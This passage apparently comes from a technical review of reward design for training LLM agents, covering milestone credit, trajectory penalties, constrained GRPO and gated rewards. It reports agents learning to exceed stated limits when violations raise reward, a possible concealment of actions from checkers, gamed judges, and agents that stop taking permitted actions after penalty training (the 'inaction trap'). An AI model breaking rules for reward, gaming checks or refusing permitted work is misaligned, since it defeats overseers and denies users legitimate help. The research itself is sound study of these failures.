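Wang, Yan and colleagues report these success rates for the 1.5B model, in per cent. Short tasks need at most four steps, medium tasks five to seven, and long tasks more than seven. GiGPO, described earlier, compares actions taken from the same state.

| Method | Short | Medium | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.7 | 73.9 | 53.5 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO | 90.7 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 86.1 |
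| BEACON | 96.8 | 87.0 | 92.9 | 91.4 |

BEACON's lead over GRPO on long tasks is large, including with a 7B model (90.0% against 64.7%). The evidence that the benefit grows with task length is weaker. With the smaller model, BEACON gained 20 points on short tasks, 13 on medium ones and 39 on long ones. The figures for long tasks are also identical to those for one type of chore, picking up two objects, so they may reflect something particular to that chore. All training used one random seed, and each evaluation used 128 samples.

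According to the paper, the share of training runs that provided a useful signal rose from 23.7% under GRPO to 82.0% under BEACON. The GRPO figure appears to leave out all failed runs, even though a failed run produces an update when others in its group succeed. The improvement is still considerable on a fairer measure, the share of samples with an advantage close to zero, which ended at around 55% under GRPO and 10% under BEACON.

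The best evidence that the milestones themselves matter comes from tests that replaced or removed them. When BEACON split runs at five random points instead, it scored 74.2%, barely better than GRPO. When it missed half of the real milestones, it still scored 82.8%. Removing the trajectory-level advantage did far more harm, reducing success on ALFWorld to 23.4%, because the agent learned actions that reached milestones but led to failure later. On WebShop, where reaching the milestones nearly amounts to completing the task, success was still 67.9% after the same change. Sub-goal credit can therefore need to be corrected using the final outcome, even when a program verifies every sub-goal.

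### ProCredit: the same progress, credited differently

ProCredit is a cleaner test of where to assign credit. Ma and colleagues used AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and reran each task's acceptance checks after every turn. Progress is the share of initially failing checks that now pass. Each turn earns 0.5 times the change in progress, so a turn that undoes earlier work loses credit, and a turn that only reads information earns nothing.

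They compared three rewards. GRPO used the outcome alone. GRPO-Φ added the final progress to the score of the whole run. ProCredit gave every run the same score as GRPO-Φ, but added a second advantage for each turn, which is the reward from that turn onward minus the average over all turns in the group. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and test set | GRPO | GRPO-Φ | ProCredit |
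|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard tasks | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| 9B, standard tasks | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 35B, standard tasks | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| 4B, harder tasks | 46.5 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| 9B, harder tasks | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| 35B, harder tasks | 66.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

GRPO-Φ beat GRPO in four of the six comparisons, but never by more than two points, which is within the variation between training runs. ProCredit beat GRPO-Φ in all six, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewarding progress helps when the credit goes to the turn that made it, and that adding progress to the run's score is not enough. This fits the earlier AppWorld experiment by Pu and colleagues, in which scoring a whole run by the share of tests passed did slightly worse than the gate.

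In an example from the paper, the user wants a wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and two others, Gym and Work, switched off. Attempt A reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. Attempt B changes the time and switches off Gym, but forgets Work. Attempt C does everything. With all three in one group, every turn in B has a negative advantage, but the advantage is less negative for its first two turns (−0.69) than for A's turns (−1.44). Training therefore does not yet encourage B's good work, but discourages it less than A's turns.

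Without C, the group contains only failures and B becomes the best attempt. B's turns have advantages between +0.57 and +0.90. The lowest is for the turn in which B wrongly declares the task complete. Because it is still positive, training reinforces that mistake too, though less than the useful turns.

The benefit is limited, since only 54.9% of all-fail groups with the 4B model and 38.6% with the 9B model contained attempts that differed in progress. ProCredit's lead also shrinks as models get larger and fail less. At 35B, RLOO, another outcome-only method, completed 78.5% of the standard tasks, practically the same as ProCredit.

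ProCredit also trained on far fewer attempts than the AppWorld agent that relied on a pure gate and reached 83.2%. It used 10,000 attempts (8 at each of 25 tasks per step, for 50 steps), compared with about 259,000 for the AppWorld agent. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress credit is most attractive to developers who cannot run many attempts per task.

Step-level credit also adds a setting that plain GRPO lacks, the discount on later rewards. When Ma and colleagues discounted later rewards by 5% per turn, ProCredit's score on the standard tasks fell by 3 points at 4B, 10 at 9B and 13 at 35B. They attribute the drop to a "length tax": among successful attempts at the same task, discounting nearly always gives the shortest one the most credit, so the agent learns to take fewer turns, even on hard tasks that need more. BEACON also uses a decay factor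 of 0.95 but restarts the decay at every milestone, so the length of the remaining task doesn't reduce an action's credit.

### Milestones inferred from the agent's own runs

BEACON needs a hand-written detector for each environment. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead infers milestones from the agent's runs. It merges eight runs of a task into a map of the states the agent visited. Any intermediate state on a successful run is a candidate milestone. A candidate's score increases with the success rate of the runs that visited it, the share of successful runs that passed through it and its number of connections to other states. States that keep appearing only in failed runs become traps, and the agent loses credit for moving toward them.

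Suppose four of eight refund attempts succeed. Five attempts verified the customer, including all four successes. Attempts that verified the customer succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the whole group, so this state gets 0.3 for the difference and 1 for appearing in every success. All eight attempts also opened the customer's message. That state gets 1 for appearing in every success too, but 0 for the difference, because the attempts that reached it are the whole group. Appearing in every success is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to which states matter.

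The experiments show the same problem. Qian and colleagues built on GraphGPO, which credits an action according to how close it brings the agent to a successful final state. GraphGPO scored 91.5% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and 74.8% on WebShop. Adding the inferred milestones with equal weights lowered the results to 89.7% and 73.8%. The full method weights each milestone by its score. It also checks whether the action leading into the milestone brought the agent closer to the goal and did better than other actions from the same state. With these changes, the results rose to 94.6% and 78.6%. The error bars come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

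Inferred milestones also help little when every run in a group fails. The method infers milestones from successful runs, so without one it can at most discourage the agent from revisiting the same states. It is better suited to an agent that already succeeds sometimes and needs to learn which of its actions led to success.

### Sub-goals for web navigation

On websites, a program often cannot tell whether the agent has made progress. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) use a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the sub-goals and check them. If the task is to review a to-do list on GitLab and open the first item, the sub-goals are to log in, go to the list, review it and open the item.

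Their training method, MiRA, turns these checks into a smooth measure of progress. If a successful run completes the first of three sub-goals at step 2 and the second at step 4, its progress is 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4, then rises steadily to 1 at the end of the run. A second model learns to predict this number from the page and the actions so far, and the agent earns a bonus whenever the prediction rises. The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, but the potential changes during training and does not return to zero at the end of a run. Wang, Gooding and colleagues accept that their method does not meet the conditions for the 1999 guarantee.

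On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma 3 12B to 43.0%. Most of the gain over the original model's 6.4%, the baseline in the paper's abstract, came from imitating demonstrations, which had already brought the model to 30.9%. The better comparison is WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, which reached 35.1% with the same model. MiRA without the progress bonus also levelled off at about 35%, so the bonus seems to add about eight points.

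MiRA's agent got stuck midway in about 21% of cases, compared with 33% for the agent that had only imitated demonstrations. But it stopped with a wrong answer in about 31% of cases, more often than before. Wang, Gooding and colleagues attribute this partly to the model that judges success during training, which often accepts the right final page without checking the details of the answer. Model-written sub-goals make partial credit possible on many more tasks, but they also let the judge's mistakes affect the reward.

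### Valid routes that miss a checkpoint

Critics object that a fixed list of sub-goals penalizes an agent for doing the task another way. Snorkel AI's *Milestone-Based Evaluation and Training for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem for agents that operate desktop and mobile apps, where different menus can lead to the same result.

How much checkpoints penalize valid alternative routes depends on what they describe. ProCredit's checks are all conditions of final success, so every valid route has to pass them. But a run can succeed without completing sub-goals that only describe a likely path. When Wang, Gooding and colleagues tested their sub-goals, completing all of them predicted success with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.60, so about 40% of successful runs missed at least one.

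Group-relative training can turn a small deduction into a large penalty for taking an alternative route. Suppose four runs all succeed, and the reward is 1 plus half the share of sub-goals reached. Three runs reach all four sub-goals and score 1.5, while the fourth takes a shortcut, skips one and scores 1.375. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference, giving the first three runs an advantage of +0.5 and the fourth −1.5. A designer can prevent this by giving full sub-goal credit to every run that passes the final check, so that sub-goals affect only how failed runs are ranked.

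Some checkpoints can also be completed in any order. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* allows partially ordered sub-goals, where only some must precede others. An agent could then receive the same credit whether it looks up the order and checks its eligibility before or after verifying the customer. The list of checkpoints can also be updated as the agent improves. Snorkel AI describes a method called ADMIRE that extracts milestones from successful runs and revises them when better strategies appear.

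### Choosing and placing checkpoints

Rewarding a result is usually safer than rewarding a particular action, because the agent can choose its own route and can less easily earn the reward without doing the work. But checks on the final result can miss necessary preparation. In the refund task, the agent may verify identity, find the order and check eligibility without changing the shop's database. ProCredit's measure would then credit run C with no progress. To reward those steps, the designer needs a verifier that reads the trajectory, as BEACON's detector does.

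Checkpoints also have to be spread through the task. If all the checks pass on the last turn, ProCredit's turn-level credit cannot distinguish between turns. Wang, Yan and colleagues warn that BEACON behaves like GRPO when there are too few milestones, and that too many make the comparisons between segments noisy. They used each environment's natural milestones and did not search for the best number.

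The first checkpoint matters most for a weak agent. Wang, Gooding and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach any sub-goal earns no bonus, so it learns from the final outcome alone. If the agent already reaches an early checkpoint in some attempts but not others, those attempts earn different rewards, which training can compare.

Finally, a designer can test a list of sub-goals before using it by checking whether runs that complete more of them succeed more often. Wang, Gooding and colleagues found that the share of sub-goals completed separated successes from failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher share than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. However, the runs came from an agent already trained on such sub-goals, which may have strengthened the link. Runs from the untrained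 agent would be a fairer test of whether the list is worth rewarding.

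## The case for penalising forbidden action sequences

Runs A and B of the refund example end with identical shop records, so a reward based on those records cannot score A higher for verifying the customer first. This is the main argument for a trajectory constraint. Li and Shi (2026) make this argument in *RLVP* for agents that phone companies on a customer's behalf. Such an agent should not keep ringing someone who doesn't answer, call outside business hours or skip a bank's authentication steps. Li and Shi call these rules outcome-neutral because following or breaking them does not determine whether the task succeeds, so an outcome reward cannot teach them, however many attempts the developer samples.

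Breaking a rule can also help the agent succeed, in which case training on outcomes makes violations more common. Shen (2026) showed this in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In one set of tasks, the agent completed computing jobs and was allowed only a limited number of requests to an outside service. Extra requests let it get more work done, which the reward measured. The instructions stated the limit, and the agent could always reach the basic goal without exceeding it.

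| | Original model | Trained on work alone | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs that met the goal with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average work done (1 = all of it) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |

The penalty subtracted 1 from the reward of any run with a violation. Work fell back almost to its original level, which suggests that most of the earlier improvement came from forbidden requests. But when the instructions allowed more requests, the penalised agent used them and did 0.965 of the work, compared with 0.834 for the original model, so it had learned when the requests were allowed rather than simply avoiding them. Shen built these tasks so that cheating would increase the reward, but agents learned to cheat even when such tasks made up only a quarter of the training data. After 128 updates on that mix, 97.9%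 of test attempts under the limit contained a violation that increased the reward.

Advocates also argue that bad moves are easier to verify than progress. A program can check a log for phone calls an agent made at midnight, but it cannot easily determine whether a conversation is bringing a billing dispute closer to a solution. Li and Shi therefore recommend using verifiers mainly for penalties. Bad moves are also common early in training, so a group of attempts usually includes some with bad moves and some without. The algorithm can then compare them even when every attempt fails.

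How much a penalty can add depends on how often successful runs break the rule. In *CXBench*, described earlier, about 80% of the runs that reached the right result broke a rule. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) found far fewer violations on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, where 95% to 99% of successful runs had none. Like τ-bench, τ²-bench checks the final database, so a forbidden change usually makes the task fail anyway. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in emails and other data, 71 of 570 successful runs contained a violation, but 26 of those were false alarms in which the checker rejected something the user had asked for. Designers can count the violations in their own successful runs before deciding whether a rule needs a penalty.

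### A checker that remembers one fact

To check "no refund before verification", a program needs to remember whether the identity check has succeeded. It starts with the answer "no" and changes it to "yes" when the identity tool reports success. If the agent calls the refund tool while the answer is still "no", the program adds 1 to the violation count. In run B, the agent might proceed like this:

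| Action in run B | Verified before the action? | Violations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order | No | 0 |
| Check eligibility | No | 0 |
| Issue refund | No | 1 |
| Verify identity | No | 1 |
| Send confirmation | Yes | 1 |

Run A contains the same refund call, and by the end of run B the agent has verified the customer, so neither the call alone nor the final state shows the violation. The checker has to judge the refund by what happened before it, and a later identity check must not erase the violation. Shen applies the same principle to an agent that publishes work with an outdated test report. If the agent renews the report afterwards, the run still counts as a violation even though the current report is valid.

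To enforce realistic rules, a checker has to remember a little more, such as which customer the agent verified. It also has to update facts that can change back. In one of Shen's examples, a user withdraws permission to use an outside service and later restores it only for public data. The checker must also track where a fact came from. Yu's checker separates the user's words from text that tools return, so an email claiming that the account holder approves a payment does not count as approval. Designers can write ordering rules as code or in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. *AgentLTL* (2026) includes checks of the form "tool A before tool D".

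### Three ways to make a violation cost reward

The simplest option is to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward, either once per run, as Shen does, or once per violation. With a per-run penalty, violations after the first don't increase the total penalty, whereas with a per-violation penalty, three premature refunds subtract 3λ.

Another option is the stricter gate described earlier. It gives zero reward to any run with a violation, so a group becomes all-fail if every successful run in it breaks the rule.

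The third option is to set a limit on violations and let the training algorithm find the penalty. The designer asks for the highest success rate at which the violation rate stays at or below a limit d. After each batch of attempts, the algorithm changes the penalty weight:

new λ = max(0, old λ + α × (violation rate − d))

The step size α controls how fast λ moves. Suppose the limit is 2%, α is 0.5 and λ is 0.5. If 22% of runs break the rule, λ rises to 0.6. If the violation rate later drops to 1%, λ falls to 0.595. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard approach to constrained optimisation, and *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it with temporal-logic rules. The designer chooses an acceptable violation rate instead of guessing how much reward to subtract for a violation. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms to avoid collisions, argues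 that a limit is preferable because results with a fixed penalty depend heavily on the chosen λ, and a fixed penalty sets no boundary.

A limit of zero causes trouble, however, because the violation rate cannot go below it, so λ can never fall. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a heating controller whose episodes could begin with the building already outside the comfort range. No policy could meet the limit, and λ climbed to its maximum of 100 in all ten training runs. A language model that samples its actions nearly always has some small chance of a violation, so a small positive limit is more practical.

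A limit on the average also permits bad individual runs. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), an agent trained under an average limit committed three violations in some episodes of a simulated task with a rule against killing. Another agent, trained with a limit of one violation per episode, earned almost the same return and exceeded its limit in only 0.4% of about 2,400 episodes. Training under an average limit may also fail to meet that limit. On a pendulum-control task in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the final models had an average violation rate of 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 points across seeds, which means that some models were almost always safe and others almost never were.

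In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared giving zero reward for violations with applying adjustable penalties. They trained a 3B vision-language model to plan four seconds of driving at a time. The benchmark's score is 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives the wrong way or runs a red light. Otherwise it is an average of graded measures such as comfort and progress along the route.

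| Training | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | Progress, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.836 |
| GRPO with the benchmark score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.944 |
| Constrained GRPO | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.796 |

Training directly on the benchmark score lowered it. The car made more progress but caused more collisions. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to giving zero to every run that breaks any rule, which removes all differences among those runs. The constrained version aimed for 99% compliance with each of three rules and scored much higher, although the car made less progress than before. This is good evidence against zeroing the reward when violations are common, as they were here, where the original model left the drivable area in about a fifth of real scenes. It is weaker evidence about agents that use tools, because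 the driving model produces each plan as a single output.

### When breaking the rule still pays

Suppose some genuine customers have forgotten their account details. An agent that insists on verification completes 70% of refunds, while one that skips it completes 95%. Write these success rates as p₁ and p₂, and let q be the chance that the checker detects the violation. With a fixed penalty, the average rewards are

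follow the rule: p₁

break the rule: p₂ − λq

Breaking the rule therefore pays whenever

p₂ − p₁ > λq

The gain in success here is 0.25. If the checker detects every violation, any λ above 0.25 makes compliance the better strategy. If it detects half of them, λ must exceed 0.5, and if it detects a tenth, 2.5. Shen derives that when detection is certain, λ must exceed the difference between the best reward available by breaking the rules and the best available within them. When the outcome reward is 1 or 0, that difference is at most 1.

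If a detected violation gets zero reward, breaking the rule earns p₂(1 − q) on average. In the example, this is more than compliance earns if the checker detects fewer than 26% of violations. A fixed penalty has a weight that the designer can raise to make up for poor detection, at least in theory, whereas zero reward does not. But a penalty has no effect on violations that the checker never detects, so agents that learn to conceal their actions are a separate problem.

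False alarms also weaken the penalty. If the checker wrongly penalises a fraction f of compliant runs, following the rule earns p₁ − λf on average, and breaking it earns more when p₂ − p₁ > λ(q − f). A checker that flags 60% of violations and 50% of compliant runs therefore deters violations no better than one that flags 10% of violations and no compliant runs. It also lowers the average reward for compliant runs by λ/2.

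These formulas show which strategy earns more on average. However, GRPO rescales rewards within each group before updating the model, which can change how much λ matters.

### How normalisation can cancel the penalty weight

Take a group of four successful runs, one of which breaks the rule. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − λ, with a mean of 1 − λ/4. The three clean runs lie λ/4 above the mean and the other lies 3λ/4 below it. The standard deviation is about 0.43λ. Dividing by it cancels λ, and the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73 whatever the size of the penalty. (These figures divide by the full group size, as Girgis and colleagues do. The sample formula used in earlier examples gives 0.5 and −1.5, and λ cancels in the same way.)

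Girgis and colleagues prove the general result. If the algorithm combines reward and cost first and normalises afterwards, the effective weight on the normalised cost is

λ × (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the combined reward)

When all runs succeed, the combined reward varies only because of the penalty. The denominator is then λ times the standard deviation of the cost, so the effective weight is 1 whatever the value of λ. This undermines the Lagrangian method, which relies on changing λ to strengthen or weaken the penalty.

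Their solution is to normalise reward and cost separately and apply λ afterwards:

advantage = normalised reward − λ × normalised cost

In the same group, the normalised reward is 0 for every run, and the normalised cost is −0.58 for each clean run and 1.73 for the violation. The penalty weight now has its intended effect:

| λ | Combined first: clean runs | Combined first: violation | Separate: clean runs | Separate: violation |
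|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.006 | −0.017 |
| 0.1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.06 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Separate normalisation introduces its own distortion by magnifying rare events. If half the runs in a group of 32 succeed and only one breaks the rule, the penalty for that violation is equivalent to losing 2.9λ of ordinary reward. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original trade-off between reward and penalty. Turning off the division by the standard deviation, which the Hugging Face trainer allows, would also stop λ from cancelling.

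The two methods were tested in a small simulated world, where an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares are lava. The agent's battery loses 5% of its charge at every step, and the agent can stand still to recharge. Stepping on lava and letting the battery fall below 10% both count as violations, each with a limit of 1%. A small neural network learned the task over 512,000 episodes, with five seeds.

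With the combined reward, both violation rates dropped almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the learned values of λ were small. With separate normalisation, the violation rates rose towards the 1% limit as λ adjusted, and training varied less between seeds. An agent that avoids every risk also reaches fewer goals, so rates near the limit may be preferable to rates near zero. In a test with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits under the combined reward. Separate normalisation let the designer reduce lava visits gradually, and the agent consistently reached the goal more often.

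On the driving benchmark, combining the signals first caused the opposite problem. The weight on staying in the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, but the model still missed its target. That version scored 0.743 on real scenes and 0.436 on synthetic ones, compared with 0.774 and 0.516 with separate normalisation. So most of the improvement over zero reward came from adjustable penalties on real scenes and from separate normalisation on synthetic ones.

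### Penalising the action itself

All the penalties so far change the score of a whole run, so plain GRPO spreads them over every action. In run B, the identity check would lose as much advantage as the premature refund. Li and Shi instead attach the penalty to the action that broke the rule. A program checks each action against what has already happened. The action's tokens receive −λ if it breaks a rule and +β if it meets an outstanding requirement, such as verifying the customer. The algorithm normalises these action scores separately from the outcome reward, then adds the two.

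The first tests used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required the agent to verify a precondition before acting, to read something before changing it, and not to repeat a request that had just been refused. Agents trained on outcomes alone solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the additional action scores, nearly all episodes were free of violations, success stayed high, and the agents took roughly as many actions as before. The result held for models from 1.7B to 8B parameters.

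The more realistic test used TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real shell commands inside an isolated container. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B with five seeds for each method:

| | Outcome reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 0.122 | 0.097 |
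| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The drop in violations is far larger than the variation between seeds. The success rates differ by less than one standard deviation, but both are so low that they are weak evidence of how the penalty would affect a capable agent's success. The results are also consistent with a loss of a fifth of the successes. The rise in productive actions rules out the simplest explanation for the drop in violations, that the agent simply did less. In a related experiment on software repair, Li and Shi acknowledge that part of such a rise comes from directly crediting productive actions. They name the low success rate as a limitation and propose a test on a stronger model.

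### The inaction trap

If the reward consists only of penalties, the highest possible score is 0, and an agent that does nothing always earns it because it breaks no rules. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap.

Adding an outcome reward gives the agent a reason to act, but only if it succeeds often enough. Let p be its chance of success, v the average number of violations per attempt, and λ the penalty per violation. Trying earns p − λv on average and doing nothing earns 0, so trying is better only if p > λv. With λ = 0.5, an agent early in training that succeeds 10% of the time and averages 0.3 violations would earn 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so it would do better by staying idle. For this agent, λ has to stay below 0.33. A penalty strong enough to deter a competent agent from taking shortcuts may therefore be too strong at the start of training. An adjustable λ can make this worse, because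 it rises fastest while violations are common, which is often when successes are still rare. It falls again once the agent is idle, but by then the agent may have stopped making the attempts it needs to recover.

Li and Shi demonstrated the trap in theorem proving. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step, with a penalty for steps that produced errors as the only reward signal. The success rate fell to essentially zero with all three seeds. When they added a credit for progress, training collapsed with two seeds and reached perfect success with the third. Three reward schemes without penalties worked with every seed. The experiment is better evidence about penalties on their own than about constraints, because an error in a proof does not violate an outcome-neutral rule.

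An agent can fall into this trap even when it has an outcome reward. On airline customer-service tasks in the style of τ-bench, Li and Shi added general rules, such as confirming before making a risky tool call. Within a few updates, the agent stopped making those calls. Rules taken from the airline's actual policy, such as not changing a basic-economy reservation, avoided the collapse but did not beat the outcome reward alone. In one comparison, the average reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 with the outcome reward alone and from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy rules. The rules specify which changes the airline permits, but the agent's remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted.

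Yu ran into the same problem with a different training method, which defines a reward of success minus λ times the number of violations but uses it only to sort runs into good and bad examples, then trains the model to prefer the good ones. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the resulting agent made no changes to the database in 60 simulated conversations, so its violation rate on database changes was 0 out of 0. It still passed 31.7% of the conversations, because some tasks require no change. The original model had passed only 21.7%, so the success rate alone would have hidden that the trained agent no longer made changes even when a task required them.

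The method worked better on AgentDojo, where the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3% and overall success did not fall. But part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding actions even when they were permitted. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, success fell from 64.3% to zero. Yu traces this to the training examples. If an action appears only in forbidden contexts, the model can satisfy the training objective by never taking it. The banking data had no examples of permitted payments, and the agent's permitted payments on new tasks fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. Permitted examples are necessary but may not be sufficient, since the agent also stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks, even though the data included 25 permitted uses.

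Shen's agent met the minimum goal in every attempt, as the original model had, so it had not learned to be idle. An agent that can already do the task within the rules has much less to gain from doing nothing.

### Four design rules for penalties

Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise a specific action that a program can verify, never a lack of progress. If unproductive steps cost reward, the cheapest response is to take no steps.
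2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to influence how the agent acts.
3. Give credit for the compliant action as well as a penalty for the forbidden one. The refund agent would earn something for verifying the customer and lose something for paying too early.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes behaves correctly during training, and that it cannot easily game the check. Li and Shi add a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour at the start, because credit cannot reinforce an action that the agent never takes.

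Li and Shi also phase out the action scores once the agent complies reliably. When they removed the scripted examples and the credit for meeting requirements, training no longer produced compliant and successful agents with every seed. This credit is a form of partial credit, so a designer who follows the third rule also takes on some of the risks of partial credit. Li and Shi limit those risks by giving credit only when the agent meets a requirement that is still outstanding, so verifying the same customer twice should not earn credit twice.

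The evidence for the warning about gaming comes from replacing the fixed rules with a judge that was a copy of the agent's own language model. The judge caught every violation, and 94% of the violations it flagged were real, but training with it left violations at 0.94 per episode and success at zero. With the fixed rules, violations fell to 0.38 per episode and success averaged 0.33 over three seeds. The standard deviation of that success rate was 0.47, which is what one fully successful seed and two complete failures would produce. The fixed rules did better, but training with them did not reliably produce success in this experiment, which used no outcome reward.

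### Withdrawing credit instead of adding a penalty

The process weights in *Intern-S2-Preview*, described earlier, are a milder alternative because they only reduce or reverse the credit for a bad step in a run with a positive advantage. The weights apply to malformed tool calls, repeated failed calls and running out of turns.

This largely avoids the inaction trap. An idle agent fails the task, and it gains no relative advantage because the weights never lower an active run's score. In run B, a negative weight on the premature refund would discourage that action while keeping the credit for the other four steps.

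But the method cannot teach an outcome-neutral rule to an agent that always succeeds. Every advantage in such a group is 0, so weighting them has no effect. *Intern-S2-Preview* replaces groups whose rewards are identical in its reasoning training. The weights also cannot single out the unverified refund in run D, because every step of a failed run gets the same negative advantage. They suit technical mistakes that an agent makes in some of its successful runs. A rule that the agent must follow even when every attempt succeeds needs a penalty that does not depend on the outcome.

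## The case for a gate followed by a graded score

A single reward can also combine the three designs. A designer can put the requirements that every acceptable run must meet into a gate, then rank the runs that pass with a graded score. The main argument for this is that strengths elsewhere can make up for only some failings. A shop may accept a slightly curt message in return for a faster refund, but politeness can't make up for sending money to a stranger. A weighted sum lets other strengths offset both failings, while a hard gate alone gives every passing run the same score.

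### Four ways to combine a requirement with a grade

Let g be 1 if a run meets the requirement and 0 otherwise, and let Q be a graded score between 0 and 1.

- A weighted sum pays R = w·g + (1 − w)·Q, where w is the weight on the requirement.
- A gate times a graded score pays R = g·Q.
- An ordered sequence checks several requirements in turn and stops at the first failure, so R = g₁·g₂·…·gₖ·Q.
- A soft gate with a floor pays R = [g + (1 − g)·m]·Q, where m is the share of the graded score that a failing run keeps.

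In the refund example, let g be 1 if the agent never issued a refund before verifying identity, and let Q be the share of the five steps completed. The table uses w = 0.2 and m = 0.2.

| Run | g | Q | Weighted sum | Gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all steps, in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: all steps, refund before verification | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C: first three steps only | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
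| D: look-up and unverified refund only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.08 |

B scores higher than C under the sum. Breaking the rule lowers the reward by 0.2 and each completed step adds 0.16, so B's two extra steps outweigh its violation. If these four runs form a group, B's advantage is +0.35 and training makes the premature refund more likely. Raising w above 0.29 would put C ahead, but it would also raise the reward for doing nothing, because an idle agent never breaks the rule. With w = 0.5, an idle run earns 0.5, as much as B and more than D.

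The gate avoids both problems. An idle run earns 1 × 0 = 0, B's advantage falls to −0.82, and C's rises to +0.41. C's positive advantage also reinforces stopping early, but that advantage depends on the other runs in its group. In a group with two runs like A, one like C and one like D, C would score slightly below the average.

A gate also differs from a fixed penalty because it takes away whatever the run has earned. The violation lowers B's reward by 1 and D's by only 0.4, whereas a fixed penalty would lower both by the same amount. Under a hard gate, nothing the agent does after breaking the rule can change its reward. Even if Q included credit for reporting the mistake to an employee, a hard gate would cancel that credit, while a soft gate would keep a fifth of it.

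### The same rules in code

OpenEnv, a framework for building training environments, provides these rules as ready-made containers. As Hugging Face's *Rubrics* explains, a rubric in OpenEnv is a piece of code that returns a score. `WeightedSum` adds up several scores, using weights that must total 1. `Gate` returns 0 if a score is below a threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged. `Sequential` runs its rubrics in order, returns 0 as soon as one of them scores 0, and skips the rest. For the refund task, a designer might write the following, where the three inner rubrics are hypothetical:

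```python
reward = Sequential(
    Gate(VerifiedBeforeRefund(), threshold=1.0),
    WeightedSum([StepsCompleted(), PoliteTone()], weights=[0.8, 0.2]),
)
```

The documentation's pipelines also put the graded score last, which suggests that `Sequential` returns that score when every gate passes. If the checks that use little compute come first, a language-model judge has to evaluate only the runs that pass them. The order of the gates does not affect which runs score 0.

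`VerifiedBeforeRefund` needs the history of the run, so it could build on OpenEnv's `TrajectoryRubric`, which stores every action and observation and computes its score when the run ends.

A `Gate` only controls the score it encloses, so its position matters. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a gate on compilation sits inside a weighted sum with a weight of 0.2, next to the share of tests passed (0.5) and code style (0.3). A program that doesn't compile can still score 0.3 for style. In another example, the same gate comes first in a `Sequential`, and a program that doesn't compile scores 0.

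Thresholds also create jumps in the reward. One pipeline requires at least half the tests to pass, then sets the reward to 0.7 times the share passed plus 0.3 times the style score. For a program with a style score of 1, passing the 50th of 100 tests raises the reward from 0 to 0.65, while passing the 51st adds only 0.007. If one test is unreliable, chance can therefore decide most of the reward for a program near the threshold.

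### A comparison from mathematics

One of the few direct comparisons of hard, soft and absent gates is about mathematics, not agent work. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 105 problems whose final part usually asks for a proof. A language model judged whether each answer was correct and rated its reasoning p from 1 to 5. The reward was

R = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if the answer was correct, and 0 otherwise

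A correct answer therefore earned between 0.7 and 1, depending on its reasoning. The gate is there because the problem states the claim to be proved, so a model can copy that claim as its conclusion and write invalid steps that read well before it.

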